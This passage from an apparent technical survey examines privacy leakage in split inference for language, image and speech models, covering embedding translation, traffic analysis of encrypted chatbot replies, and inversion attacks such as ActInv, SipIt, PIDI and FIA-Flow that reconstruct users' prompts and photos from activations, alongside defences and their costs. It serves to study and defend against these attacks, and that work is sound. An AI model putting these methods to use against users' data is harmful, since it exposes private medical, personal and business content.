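Converting a text's embedding counted as a success if the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings belonged to the same text. For models built on different base networks, conversion succeeded 82% to 100% of the time on questions and answers like those used in training, and 1% to 60% of the time on patient records, which were very different from the training text.

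Jha and colleagues also tried to infer facts about the documents, which gives a rough measure of how much protection an unknown encoder provides. They matched each tweet to the closest of 19 topics and each patient record to the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions. They counted a record as a success if at least one of the ten was correct. The ranges below cover pairs of models with different base networks.

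| Information sought | Encoder known | Encoder unknown, vectors converted |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a tweet | 24–34% | 24–37% |
| A disease in a patient record | 76–100% | 9–36% |

Hiding the encoder made no real difference for tweets but substantially protected the medical records. It didn't make them safe, and Jha and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound. They also passed converted embeddings of 50 company emails to an existing tool that reconstructs text. For the best pair of models, a language model used as a judge rated the output as revealing information about 80% of the emails. The reconstructions were rough, but some included names, dates or the purpose of the message.

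The method needs a lot of data. With a million embeddings from the familiar model, Jha and colleagues got 92% correct matches using a million embeddings from the unknown model, 81% using 50,000, and only 1% using 10,000. The method would therefore suit someone who had stolen a company's archive better than someone who had intercepted a few requests. Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses simpler, linear transformations for the same alignment.

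Applying vec2vec to speech tensors would take further work. It converts one vector per text, while ESRT sends 40 or 80 related vectors per recording. Vec2vec also did much worse with CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, where between 0% and 72% of matches were correct. An attacker who wants to read tensors from ESRT-4B doesn't need vec2vec, because the encoder and Q-Former are public.

### Whom label removal stops, and what it costs

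Removing labels protects users from people who read messages without analysing the tensors. An employee searching logs for Uyghur speakers, or a program sorting stored requests by language, would have no language tag to use. This helps because casual searches require little skill and can cover millions of users at once. A thief with only a few tensors from an encoder they can't identify would also have difficulty without the labels, which would have made their work easy.

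Removing the labels doesn't stop the server's operator, who has the encoder and can train a probe on public speech. An outsider who has the same encoder and obtains the tensors can do the same. An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection couldn't read the labels even before they were removed, but researchers have identified the language of encrypted calls from packet sizes.

The cost depends on what the server uses the label for:

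| Label | Can someone recover it from the tensor? | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Source language | Usually, with a trained probe | Retraining the server's half to work without the tag, with likely errors between similar languages |
| Target language | No | The server can't translate, unless the device requests extra languages and discards the results |
| Cloud model | Only if the models use different encoders or Q-Formers | The service must choose the model in some other way |
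| Encoder version | Probably, given tensors from the candidate versions | The server may run a second half that doesn't match |
| File identifier | No, but identical tensors reveal a repeated recording | Another upload for every further translation |

Du and colleagues introduced ESRT's tags to stop the language model from switching languages unexpectedly, and report that the tags also speed up its output. Li and colleagues have the device identify the language of a prompt locally, but that gives no privacy if the device then sends the identified language to the server. Hiding a target language among all 44 options would require the server to write 44 translations for each one the user wanted.

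To match the tensor shape of the main variants, ESRT-12B-Lite would have to send 80 vectors instead of 40, which would cancel the saving it was designed to provide. Filling the extra space with zeros would hide the difference only from someone who could see the message's size but not read the tensor.

An easier measure is to let the server use the labels and then delete them, or store them separately from the tensors under stricter access rules. Translation quality would stay the same, but a thief who copied only the tensors would have to identify the encoder and train a probe before sorting them by language.

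## What duration, payload size and request timing reveal

Deleting a language tag doesn't hide a message's size or arrival time. Anyone who can read the tensor may be able to infer from its values how long the user spoke. An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection can't read those values but still sees the size, time and direction of each message. Padding every recording to 30 seconds hides the speech length from the eavesdropper, but not from the server.

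### Silence inside a padded window

Padding fixes how many numbers the tensor contains, but speech and silence still produce different numbers. Suppose the user speaks for a fraction *s* of the window. If the encoder's vectors average *a* during speech and *b* during silence, their average over the whole window is

*m* = *s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *b*

An attacker who has estimated *a* and *b* from public recordings can solve this for *s*, but only roughly, because *a* varies with the speaker and the words. A Q-Former complicates the calculation by weighting some moments more than others, but a network can learn the relationship from recordings of known length. That would explain why the unintelligible reconstruction in the first version of the ESRT paper still had roughly the right duration.

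Filling the rest of the window with background noise would probably do little to hide how long the speech lasts, because the encoder has to distinguish speech from noise for the server to transcribe the words.

### Values and positions in a sparse tensor

Some systems shrink the tensor by keeping only its largest values and setting the rest to zero, which makes it sparse. The device then sends the kept values and their positions so the server can rebuild the tensor. Engineers usually treat the positions as bookkeeping. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek tested how much the values and the positions each reveal about a photo (*A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, 2026).

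They split ResNet-18, an image classifier, after its second group of layers and kept the largest 5% of the activations. For the small photos in TinyImageNet, that meant 409 values out of 8,192. If a device keeps a fraction *ρ* of the activations and spends *b* bits on each value, the message needs at most about

*R* = *H*₂(*ρ*) + *ρb*

bits per activation, where *H*₂(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*) is the cost of the positions. With 16-bit values, the positions of one photo take up about 290 bytes and the values about 820. The whole tensor would take up 16,384.

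To test the positions and values separately, Hoefler and colleagues made one version of the message with only a map of ones and zeros marking the positions, and another with the real values moved to random positions, chosen afresh for every photo. They trained a network to reconstruct photos from each version and scored the results with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. They also used reconstructed faces from another collection to search a gallery of 211 people, where a random guess would be right 0.47% of the time.

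| What the device sends | Server's accuracy | Reconstruction (SSIM) | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tensor | 53.1% | 0.559 | 38.4% |
| Kept values in their true positions | 52.2% | 0.435 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 49.8% | 0.428 | 24.5% |
| Kept values in random positions | 16.2% | 0.145 | 1.1% |
| Random positions only | 15.5% | 0.142 | 0.6% |

The positions revealed almost as much as the complete sparse tensor, while the values alone revealed almost nothing. Each position stands for one learned visual pattern at one place in the photo, so the positions roughly describe what appears where. When Hoefler and colleagues shuffled either the patterns or the places, the SSIM fell to about 0.13. In case the first network was badly suited to unordered values, they also tried two attacks designed for them, which did no better.

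When Hoefler and colleagues trained the network only on people who were not in the test, it still ranked the right person first 20.8% of the time, so this result can't be explained by the network having seen the same faces in training.

The measured leakage depended heavily on the choice of attack. On faces, a white-box attack that adjusted a guessed image until it produced the observed positions scored only 0.076, while the trained network scored 0.751. A developer who ran only the white-box attack would have concluded that the positions were nearly harmless. On TinyImageNet, 100 training photos were enough for the trained network to beat the white-box attack.

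Sending fewer values reduced the leakage slowly. With 2% of the activations kept, their positions took 0.141 bits per activation to encode and still allowed photos to be reconstructed with an SSIM of 0.349. Using the same positions for every photo stops the positions from leaking information, but the values then leak it, and the unchanged server classified only 11% of photos correctly. An earlier defence from the same team, *Leveraging Sparsity for Privacy in Collaborative Inference*, adds noise to both the positions and the values.

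ESRT's tensor isn't sparse, and these experiments used only images, so the numbers don't apply to speech. Hoefler and colleagues calculated the message sizes instead of measuring compressed files. A real compressor would need fewer bytes for some photos than for others, so an eavesdropper could learn something about a photo from the message size alone.

### Encrypted uploads

TLS barely changes the length of a message. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) give the relationship as

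size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*

where *C* is a small constant. In Cunningham's prototype, each prompt token adds 8,192 bytes to the upload, so an eavesdropper can divide the upload's size by 8,192 to count the tokens. An unpadded speech tensor would be similarly revealing. Whisper's encoder produces 128,000 bytes for each second of sound.

The length of a prompt can suggest what kind of question it is. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted requests in six categories, such as summarising and writing code. Median request sizes ranged from 78 to 1,388 bytes by category. From the requests alone, a classifier picked the right category 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

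ESRT's uploads have a fixed size, so a two-second question and a 25-second answer produce uploads of the same size. If an app cuts longer recordings into 30-second windows, the number of uploads still reveals the total length to within half a minute. If an app uploads each remark in a live conversation as soon as the speaker stops, the upload times would show when each turn ended, and the gaps between them would put an upper limit on each remark's length.

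ESRT's feature cache also makes repeat requests visibly smaller, because only the first request for a recording includes the tensor and later ones send a short file identifier. An eavesdropper who sees a tiny request followed by a full reply can infer that the user wanted an earlier recording in another language, and can count the languages, without reading the identifier. Padding these requests to the size of a tensor would hide the repeats but cancel the saving in data sent.

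Cunningham's server deletes a session and its cache after five minutes of inactivity. A user who returned later would have to upload the whole conversation again, and the size of that upload would reveal the conversation's length.

A pattern of many requests can reveal the task behind them. Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of AI agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly, working on ten kinds of task such as bug fixing and contract analysis. Without message sizes, a classifier identified the task 54.0% or 58.7% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised, compared with 10% for guessing. With message sizes, it was right about 86% of the time.

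### Languages in encrypted phone calls

Message sizes were known to leak information about internet calls long before split inference. Many call programs used variable-bit-rate codecs, which use more bits for sounds that are hard to encode. The Speex codec, for example, uses more bits for vowels than for sounds like "s" and "f". The program sends a packet every 20 milliseconds, and encryption preserves the packet's length, so the sequence of packet lengths reflects the sequence of sounds.

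In *Language Identification of Encrypted VoIP Traffic* (2007), Wright, Ballard and colleagues used these packet lengths to identify the language of a call. They played recordings of 2,066 people, about two minutes each and covering 21 languages, over an internet call. Their first classifier counted how often each run of three packet lengths occurred and was right 16.3% of the time, compared with 4.8% for guessing. They then sorted the nine possible lengths into three groups and counted runs of four, which raised the accuracy to 66%. Accuracy exceeded 90% for 14 of the languages, but the classifier never identified Czech, Spanish or Vietnamese correctly on its first guess.

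The large improvement came from the same packets, so the first result had badly underestimated the leak. ESRT avoids this leak by sending one block of fixed size per window. Compressing that block with a variable-length code might bring the leak back.

### The length and pace of replies

Chatbots usually send each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so an eavesdropper can see a long series of packet sizes and times. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues, who used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct 27% of replies and infer the topic of 53%.

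McDonald and Bar Or designed an attack called Whisper Leak (unrelated to the Whisper speech model) to detect conversations about a single topic. They asked 28 language models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted replies. They scored the classifiers by combining precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with recall (the share of on-topic conversations that are flagged). The best classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models.

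They also projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. If *r* is the recall and *f* the share of unrelated conversations flagged by mistake, the precision is

*r* / (*r* + 10,000*f*)

For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 5% to 20%. This means that the test produced no false alarms at those recall levels, but someone monitoring millions of conversations should expect some. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the precision fell to 10.5% at a recall of 50%, which corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,300 unrelated conversations.

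Replies can also reveal which model wrote them. Pouryousef and colleagues distinguished 10 models with 97.7% accuracy and 20 with about 92%. They ran all the models themselves and assumed that the attacker had sample traffic from every candidate, so an attack on a busy commercial service might be less accurate. Still, equal tensor shapes may not hide ESRT's cloud model, because an eavesdropper might tell two models apart by how they stream their replies, even if both received identical tensors.

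The target language is a similar case. It leaves no trace in ESRT's tensor, but it affects the reply. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used the fact that language models need more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others. Each token takes about the same time to generate, so the total time gives an estimate of the number of tokens, even if the server sends the whole reply at once. Their attacker made two measurements:

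- bytes in the reply ÷ tokens in the reply
- bytes in the reply ÷ bytes in the request

The attacker collected both measurements for 1,000 translations into each language, then compared them with up to 50 requests from one user. Across three translation models and 10 to 13 target languages, the average precision was 76% to 83%. ESRT's fixed upload size would make the second measurement much less useful. The first would remain, but no one has published a test of this attack on ESRT.

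### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by guessing several tokens with little compute and having the full model check them together. More guesses are correct in easy passages than in hard ones. If the server sends all the tokens from one step in a single packet, the packet's size shows how many guesses were correct.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this pattern to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Depending on the guessing method, they were right 77.6% to 100% of the time when the output was fairly predictable and 24% to 99.6% of the time when it was more random, compared with 2% by chance. They had recorded the exact questions in advance. When they trained on other questions about common diseases instead, they recovered the disease or symptom 20% to 40% of the time.

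Wei and colleagues studied guessing and checking tokens on one server. Splitting this work between device and cloud could expose a similar pattern in traffic in both directions. Cunningham's system uses lookahead decoding, one of the four methods Wei and colleagues tested, and accepts 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per step on average. The tensor grows with the number of tokens sent for checking, so its size may vary with how predictable the text is. Cunningham notes that a malicious cloud could use timing to identify queries but treats defences as out of scope.

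In Xue and colleagues' speech system, which describes a speaker's emotions, traffic is more directly linked to content. The device contacts the cloud only when its confidence in a token is low. Tokens are checked in blocks of three after a correction, seven after at least two fully accepted blocks, and five otherwise. An eavesdropper who could distinguish these block sizes would learn where the device's output had needed correction. Testing would be needed to show how much that reveals about the speaker's emotions.

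### What it costs to hide sizes and times

Padding hides message sizes completely only if it makes all messages the same length. Wright and colleagues found that rounding call packets up to multiples of 128 bits added 8.7% to the traffic and left their attack's accuracy at 62.5%. Rounding up to multiples of 512 bits made all packets the same size and cut accuracy to 6.9%, close to guessing, but added 42.2% to the traffic. They also suggested a constant-bit-rate codec, which would use the extra bits to improve sound quality. *Multi-Class Traffic Morphing for Encrypted VoIP Communication*, by Moore, Tan and colleagues, studies padding that disguises the distribution of packet sizes.

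For ESRT-12B-Lite, the cost of a fixed size depends on the length of the clip. Raw 16 kHz, 16-bit audio takes up 32,000 bytes a second, so Du and colleagues calculate that the 61,440-byte tensor breaks even at

61,440 / 32,000 = 1.92 seconds

The table also shows a speech codec running at 16 kilobits a second.

| Clip | Raw audio, bytes | Codec, bytes | Tensor, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 32,000 | 2,000 | 61,440 |
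| 1.92 seconds | 61,440 | 3,840 | 61,440 |
| 5 seconds | 160,000 | 10,000 | 61,440 |
| 30 seconds | 960,000 | 60,000 | 61,440 |

For a one-second reply such as "Yes, please", the tensor is nearly twice the size of the raw audio and about 30 times the size of the compressed audio. It remains larger than the compressed audio for any clip up to the 30-second limit. However, padding raw audio to 30 seconds would take 960,000 bytes per clip, so the Q-Former makes it possible to hide the duration from an eavesdropper with much less data.

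Text prompts have no natural maximum length as short as 30 seconds of speech. A device could round the number of tokens up to the next power of two, which would keep the upload below twice its original size. Prompts of up to 4,096 tokens would then have only 13 possible sizes. In Cunningham's prototype, the upload for a 65-token prompt would grow from about 532,000 bytes to about 1,049,000.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences for streamed replies, and Wei and colleagues tested three against their attack on speculative decoding.

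| Defence | Attack | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Chatbot topic | Score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Batches of five tokens | Chatbot topic | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text arrives in jumps |
| Dummy packets | Chatbot topic | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Combining several steps | Speculative decoding | Accuracy fell by up to 50% | Text arrives in jumps |
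| Random padding | Speculative decoding | Accuracy fell by 70% | Payload up to 8.7 times as large |
| Padding to a fixed size | Speculative decoding | Accuracy fell by 98% | Payload 230 times as large |

The chatbot results are for GPT-4o mini, which remained unusually easy to attack. Batching worked much better for most of the other models that McDonald and Bar Or tried. Batching is harder to use in a system like Cunningham's, where the device needs the cloud's answer before it can compute the next step, so holding back messages would stop the model from generating text.

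Constant-rate sending hides both size and timing. The device sends a fixed-size message at fixed intervals, using a dummy when it has no real data, and the server does the same with its replies. An ESRT-12B-Lite device that sent one tensor every 30 seconds would upload 7.4 megabytes an hour, but a finished recording would wait an average of 15 seconds to be sent. Sending every two seconds would cut the average wait to one second but raise the traffic to 111 megabytes an hour, about as much as streaming raw audio nonstop.

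Random delays use no extra bandwidth but give weaker protection, because an attacker can average them out. If the delays have a standard deviation of one second, averaging over 50 replies reduces the uncertainty to 1/√50, or about 0.14 seconds. Delays also leave message sizes unchanged. Pouryousef and colleagues found that hiding only packet sizes or only timing would do little to prevent model identification. The pattern of bursts, or runs of packets in one direction, was the most useful signal and alone identified the model 94.2% of the time.

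By November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had introduced fixes in response to McDonald and Bar Or's warning, while some other providers had declined or hadn't replied. According to *NetEcho* (2025), OpenAI and others padded traffic from their web chatbots but not from the interfaces developers use to connect their own apps.

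## Recovering the text, image or sound that was processed

Someone who can read the tensor can attempt an inversion attack, which reconstructs the input itself, not just properties such as the length of a recording or the language of a prompt. These attacks recover typed prompts almost perfectly when the attacker knows the device's part of the model. An attacker without the weights can often reconstruct a recognisable version of a photo. There is much less evidence about speech.

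### Matching the activations or learning to reverse them

One way to invert a tensor is to guess an input and keep correcting the guess. The attacker runs a candidate input *x* through the device's model *M*, compares the result with the captured tensor *f*, and adjusts the candidate to bring the two closer. After many rounds, the attack returns

*x̂* = argmin_x *D*(*M*(*x*), *f*)

where *D* measures distance. To find out which adjustment reduces *D*, the attacker normally computes its gradient, which requires *M*'s weights. The whole search starts again for each captured tensor.

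An attacker can instead train a network *G* on pairs of inputs and tensors, which doesn't require the weights. Once trained, *G* reconstructs the input from a new tensor in a single pass.

If *M* has discarded some detail of the input, several different inputs produce the same tensor. An attacker who uses optimisation may recover any of them, while a network trained to minimise squared error learns their average, *G*(*f*) = E[*x* | *f*]. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* attributes the blurry pictures from many trained inverters to this averaging. For example, if an edge could lie in either of two places, the average shows a grey smear across both.

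Attackers can also combine the two methods. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) used a simple trained decoder to propose 32 candidate tokens for each position in a text, then ran the candidates through the model and kept those whose activations best matched the captured ones. On GPT-2, a small language model, this recovered 94.2% of tokens from activations after the sixth layer.

### How ActInv reconstructs a prompt

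Text is hard to optimise because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't move the word "fever" slightly towards "cough", and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. Fan and Wang's attack, ActInv, avoids this problem by optimising embeddings, which can take any value, and converting them to tokens at the end.

The attacker fills a table *ĥ*₀ with embeddings picked at random from the model's vocabulary, one for each row of the captured tensor, and runs it through the device's blocks, *F*. They then adjust the table for 2,000 rounds to solve

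*ĥ*₀* = argmin *D*(*F*(*ĥ*₀), *h*ₖ)

where *h*ₖ is the captured tensor and *D* is the cosine distance, which depends on the direction of the vectors but not their length. Finally, the attacker replaces each row *j* with the token *v* whose embedding *e*ᵥ is nearest:

*x̂*ⱼ = argmin_v *D*(*ĥ*₀*[*j*], *e*ᵥ)

This last step removes small errors. The attacker recovers the right token whenever a row ends up closer to that token's embedding than to any other, so an imperfect optimisation can still recover the text exactly.

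ActInv is a white-box attack, so the server needs the device's weights, including the embedding table. Fan and Wang ran the first five blocks on the device and tested six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 30 billion parameters) and four Falcon3 models (1 to 10 billion). The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general questions averaging 36 tokens, and from the medical dialogues in iCliniq.

The attack's precision is the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct, and its recall is the share of the original tokens that it recovered. Both exceeded 98% in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The attack did worst on Falcon3-1B, where its lowest precision was 95.7% and its lowest recall was 92.1%. At 98% recall, the attacker would miss about two tokens of a 112-token medical question.

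The attack takes seconds to minutes, though Fan and Wang's timings are inconsistent. They estimate that a 100-token prompt takes 20 seconds with 1,000 rounds of optimisation, enough to recover most of the meaning, and 40 seconds with 2,000. But they also report 0.20 seconds per token for every 100 rounds, which would mean 200 and 400 seconds. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, the attack averaged 7.2 minutes per prompt. Even at that speed, an operator could target a particular user, but reading everyone's prompts would take a lot of computing time.

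### Noise and missing values

Fan and Wang also tested two simple defences that alter the tensor just before the device sends it. One adds random Gaussian noise to every number, and the other, sparsification, sets the smallest numbers to zero. To measure how the defences affected answer quality, they had GPT-4o grade the model's answers from 0 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and style. The table shows ActInv's precision on AlpacaEval and the average grade.

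| Defence | Qwen3-0.6B: precision | Qwen3-0.6B: grade | Falcon3-1B: precision | Falcon3-1B: grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, variance 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| Noise, variance 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| Noise, variance 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |
| 10% set to zero | 99.7% | 3.13 | 95.6% | 2.30 |
| 50% set to zero | 92.9% | 2.36 | 94.3% | 0.89 |
| 70% set to zero | 69.6% | 1.84 | 88.4% | 0.49 |
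| 90% set to zero | 27.8% | 1.62 | 34.4% | 0.53 |

The strongest noise made Falcon3-1B's answers almost worthless, yet the attacker still recovered most of the prompt. This happens because the server's remaining layers need activations close to those they were trained on, whereas ActInv only needs each row to be closer to the right token than to any other.

The defender did slightly better on Qwen3-0.6B, where the strongest noise stopped the attack but also ruined the answers. Larger models didn't help the defender. With 70% of the values set to zero, ActInv's precision was still 82.9% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 69.6% on the smallest Qwen3 model.

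An attack that failed to recover every word would still expose some prompts. A person who reads 70% of the tokens in a question about an illness can often work out the illness, and rare medical terms seem to be the easiest to recover. Fan and Wang found iCliniq harder to defend than AlpacaEval, and they attribute this to specialised words having embeddings far from those of other words.

### Four other attacks on prompts

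Fan and Wang compared ActInv with four earlier attacks on Qwen3-8B. PIA, the attack by Qu and colleagues on models shared among volunteers, also optimises embeddings, but uses a second language model to help choose plausible tokens. TBS, published by Dong and colleagues in 2025, restricts the search to a smaller set of directions derived from the vocabulary. SipIt recovers one token at a time. A1, Fan and Wang's label for the attack in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), trains a network to predict tokens from hidden states.

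The scores below are averages of precision and recall. Because SipIt is slow, Fan and Wang cut the prompts to a tenth of their length for that comparison, leaving only about four tokens on average.

| Attack | Prompts | No defence | With a defence | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Full | 43.1% | 18.6% (half set to zero) | 0.22 |
| TBS | Full | 88.3% | 82.0% (half set to zero) | 7.43 |
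| PIA | Full | 98.5% | 95.6% (half set to zero) | 9.59 |
| ActInv | Full | 99.5% | 96.6% (half set to zero) | 7.20 |
| SipIt | Shortened | 99.7% | 90.6% (noise, variance 0.1) | 4.92 |
| ActInv | Shortened | 99.7% | 90.7% (noise, variance 0.1) | 0.78 |

ActInv is only slightly more accurate and slightly faster than PIA. It matters because it shows that a simple attack works without a second language model or any training data.

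A1's low score of 43% in Fan and Wang's comparison may understate what an attacker with more resources could do with the same method, because its accuracy depends heavily on how much data the attacker gathers. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* reports recovering over 90% of tokens with unlimited queries to the model, and typically more than 50% with few queries and no additional data. The time listed for A1 also excludes collecting data and training the network.

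### What the injectivity theorem implies

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard text-generating transformers are almost surely injective, which means that two different prompts never produce the same hidden state at the last position. SipIt grew out of this result.

The proof takes any two different prompts, *s* and *s*′, and treats the squared distance between their last hidden states, *r*, as a function of the model's weights *θ*:

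*g*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*; *θ*) − *r*(*s*′; *θ*)‖²

The two prompts collide, meaning they produce the same hidden state, wherever *g*(*θ*) = 0. Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so *g* is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two hidden states differ, so *g* can't be zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random therefore have zero probability of causing a collision, and the proof shows that this remains true after a finite number of ordinary training steps.

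They also searched for collisions in trained models by comparing the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, both far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

SipIt can recover a prompt one token at a time because each hidden state depends only on the current token and earlier ones. It tries different first tokens until one reproduces the first row of the tensor, keeps that token, and moves on to the second row. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials, although there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts. SipIt uses gradients to try the most likely tokens first. On a version of Mistral 7B with weights compressed to four bits, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token and recovered every ten-token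 prompt exactly, in 112 seconds on average.

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits the tensor, but finding that prompt is a separate problem, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out. A good cryptographic hash also gives practically every message its own value, but recovering the message from that value is infeasible. Language models are easier to invert because the attacker can check one token at a time. SipIt therefore needs the hidden state at every position. The last hidden state alone also identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from it to future work.

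The theorem also assumes exact numbers, while real systems round them. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that rounding could create collisions, though they found none in models with compressed weights. If a device adds noise, SipIt is certain to succeed only while the noise at each position is smaller than half of

Δ = min ‖*h*(*v*) − *h*(*v*′)‖

where *h*(*v*) is the hidden state that token *v* would produce after the tokens already recovered, and the minimum is over all pairs of different tokens. With more noise, the attack may fail or may still work. A defender can't conclude from the theorem that noise above this limit is enough.

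The evidence for ActInv is its measured accuracy. SipIt's theorem doesn't guarantee that ActInv recovers the text exactly, although Fan and Wang write that ActInv inherits this guarantee. The theorem compares sequences of real tokens, whereas ActInv searches through all possible embeddings, most of which correspond to no token. A table of such embeddings might match the tensor almost perfectly and still yield the wrong words, or the optimisation might get stuck before finding a good match.

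The theorem also doesn't cover speech, because a recording is not a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues list models for music and images as an open problem. Two different recordings might therefore produce the same ESRT tensor.

### Recovering the response as well

ActInv recovers only the prompt. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) tested whether the server could also recover the response when the device runs the model's last layers, as in Cunningham's system.

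In their setting, a company fine-tunes a pretrained model by training it further on private data for a particular task. The server's operator has the original weights of the whole model and the fine-tuned weights of the middle layers, but not the fine-tuned weights of the first and last layers, which are on the company's device. During use, the operator sees the activations that the server receives from the device and those it sends back.

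Their attack, PIDI, relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. The attacker runs the activations returned by the server through the original model's last layers to get a rough version of the response. To get a rough version of the prompt, the attacker trains a network on only 50 example texts to guess the tokens from the uploaded activations. The attacker then improves both guesses by matching activations, much as ActInv does. Since optimising a long text all at once is difficult, PIDI works through it in short patches from left to right, then adjusts all the patches together.

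The uploaded activations can also help the server recover the response. To generate each new token, the device runs the previous one through the first layers and uploads the resulting activations, so the server receives activations for every response token except the last, even if the last layers are hidden from it.

Gu and colleagues tested three models on financial, medical and general texts. On a combined score for prompts and responses, PIDI scored 0.80 to 0.99, while an earlier attack, BiSR, scored 0.32 to 0.85. Working in patches usually helped, but on the medical texts with the smallest model, the same attack without patches scored 0.93 and PIDI scored 0.90.

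Cunningham suggests fine-tuning the device's layers for each organisation, so that the operator can't download a copy. But PIDI was effective in this situation. Similarly, Politis and Pappas attacked fine-tuned GPT-2 models after the sixth layer and recovered 94.2% of tokens using only the public, pretrained copy of the device's layers. Having the exact fine-tuned layers raised this only to 94.8%. Fine-tuning would have to change the layers much more than usual for keeping them secret to be useful.

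### Photographs

In 2015 and 2016, before they thought of inversion as an attack, researchers reconstructed photos from the activations of image networks to learn what information each layer retained. *Model Inversion Attacks against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) applied the idea to split inference. It partly reconstructed the inputs, but Cunningham notes that the results were much worse at deeper split points.

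Newer attacks get sharper results by starting with a network that already knows what photos look like. FIA-Flow, which Ren and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, uses a pretrained autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress images into smaller arrays called latents and turn latents back into images. The attacker first trains a network to map the captured tensor to a rough latent, *z*ₛ. Decoding this directly gives a blurry picture. A second network, adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion, therefore predicts the correction *v* needed to reach the latent of a natural photo:

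*ẑ* = *z*ₛ + *v*(*z*ₛ)

During training, the attacker has the real photo and its latent *z*ₓ, so the network can learn the true correction, *z*ₓ − *z*ₛ. During the attack, the network corrects *z*ₛ in one step, and the autoencoder decodes the result.

FIA-Flow is a black-box attack. Ren and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photos at four depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier. They measured PSNR, which reflects how closely the pixels match (higher is better), and checked whether a classifier could identify the object in the reconstruction. They also had GPT-4o mini describe the original and the reconstruction, and counted how often the two descriptions had the same main object.

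| Split point in ResNet-50 | PSNR | Classifier correct | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of layers | 30.0 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Second group | 29.7 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Third group | 26.3 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Fourth group | 20.3 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

The attack barely weakened until the last group of layers, so a device would have to run nearly the whole network before depth offered much protection. Even in that last group, the classifier correctly identified 27.7% of the objects with only 128 training pairs, compared with 36.8% with all 4,096.

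FIA-Flow has to invent details that the tensor lacks, so a sharp reconstruction may not be accurate. In the fourth group, decoding the rough latent without the correction gave a PSNR of 20.4, almost the same as the finished attack, but the classifier recognised only 4.4% of the objects. The correction made the objects far more recognisable without making the pixels more accurate. That is good enough for an attacker who wants to know whether a photo shows a dog or a wireless router, but one trying to identify a stranger might get a clear picture of an invented person.

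The attack in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* accounts for this uncertainty by producing a different plausible photo each time it runs. An attacker could generate several and trust only the details that recur. The paper also retested FIA-Flow on five newer networks, training both attacks on 68,410 pairs. CLIP, which was never given the captured tensors, classified the reconstructions the same way as the originals 76% to 79% of the time for FIA-Flow and 79% to 81% for the new attack.

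Knowing the model's weights still helps an attacker. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) found that black-box attacks tended to produce worse pictures than white-box attacks under identical settings. But a good image generator can make up for missing weights. In Ren and colleagues' tests, FIA-Flow outperformed the best of the older white-box attacks in both the first and fourth groups of layers, where those attacks reached classifier accuracies of 65.2% and 27.3%, respectively.

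### Speech

Reconstructed speech can be intelligible without sounding like the speaker, so a test has to measure intelligibility and voice similarity separately. A speech recogniser's word error rate shows how much of the wording was recovered, and a speaker matcher's equal error rate (EER) shows how much of the voice was. For example, a synthesiser that read out a transcript in a stock voice would do well on word error rate but reveal nothing about how the speaker sounded.

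Networks that turn features back into audio are a standard part of speech synthesis. A voice-conversion system can take features from a speech recogniser or a self-supervised encoder, add another person's voiceprint, and generate the same words in that person's voice. An attacker who used such a system on captured features might get clear speech, but the voice would largely be the one they supplied.

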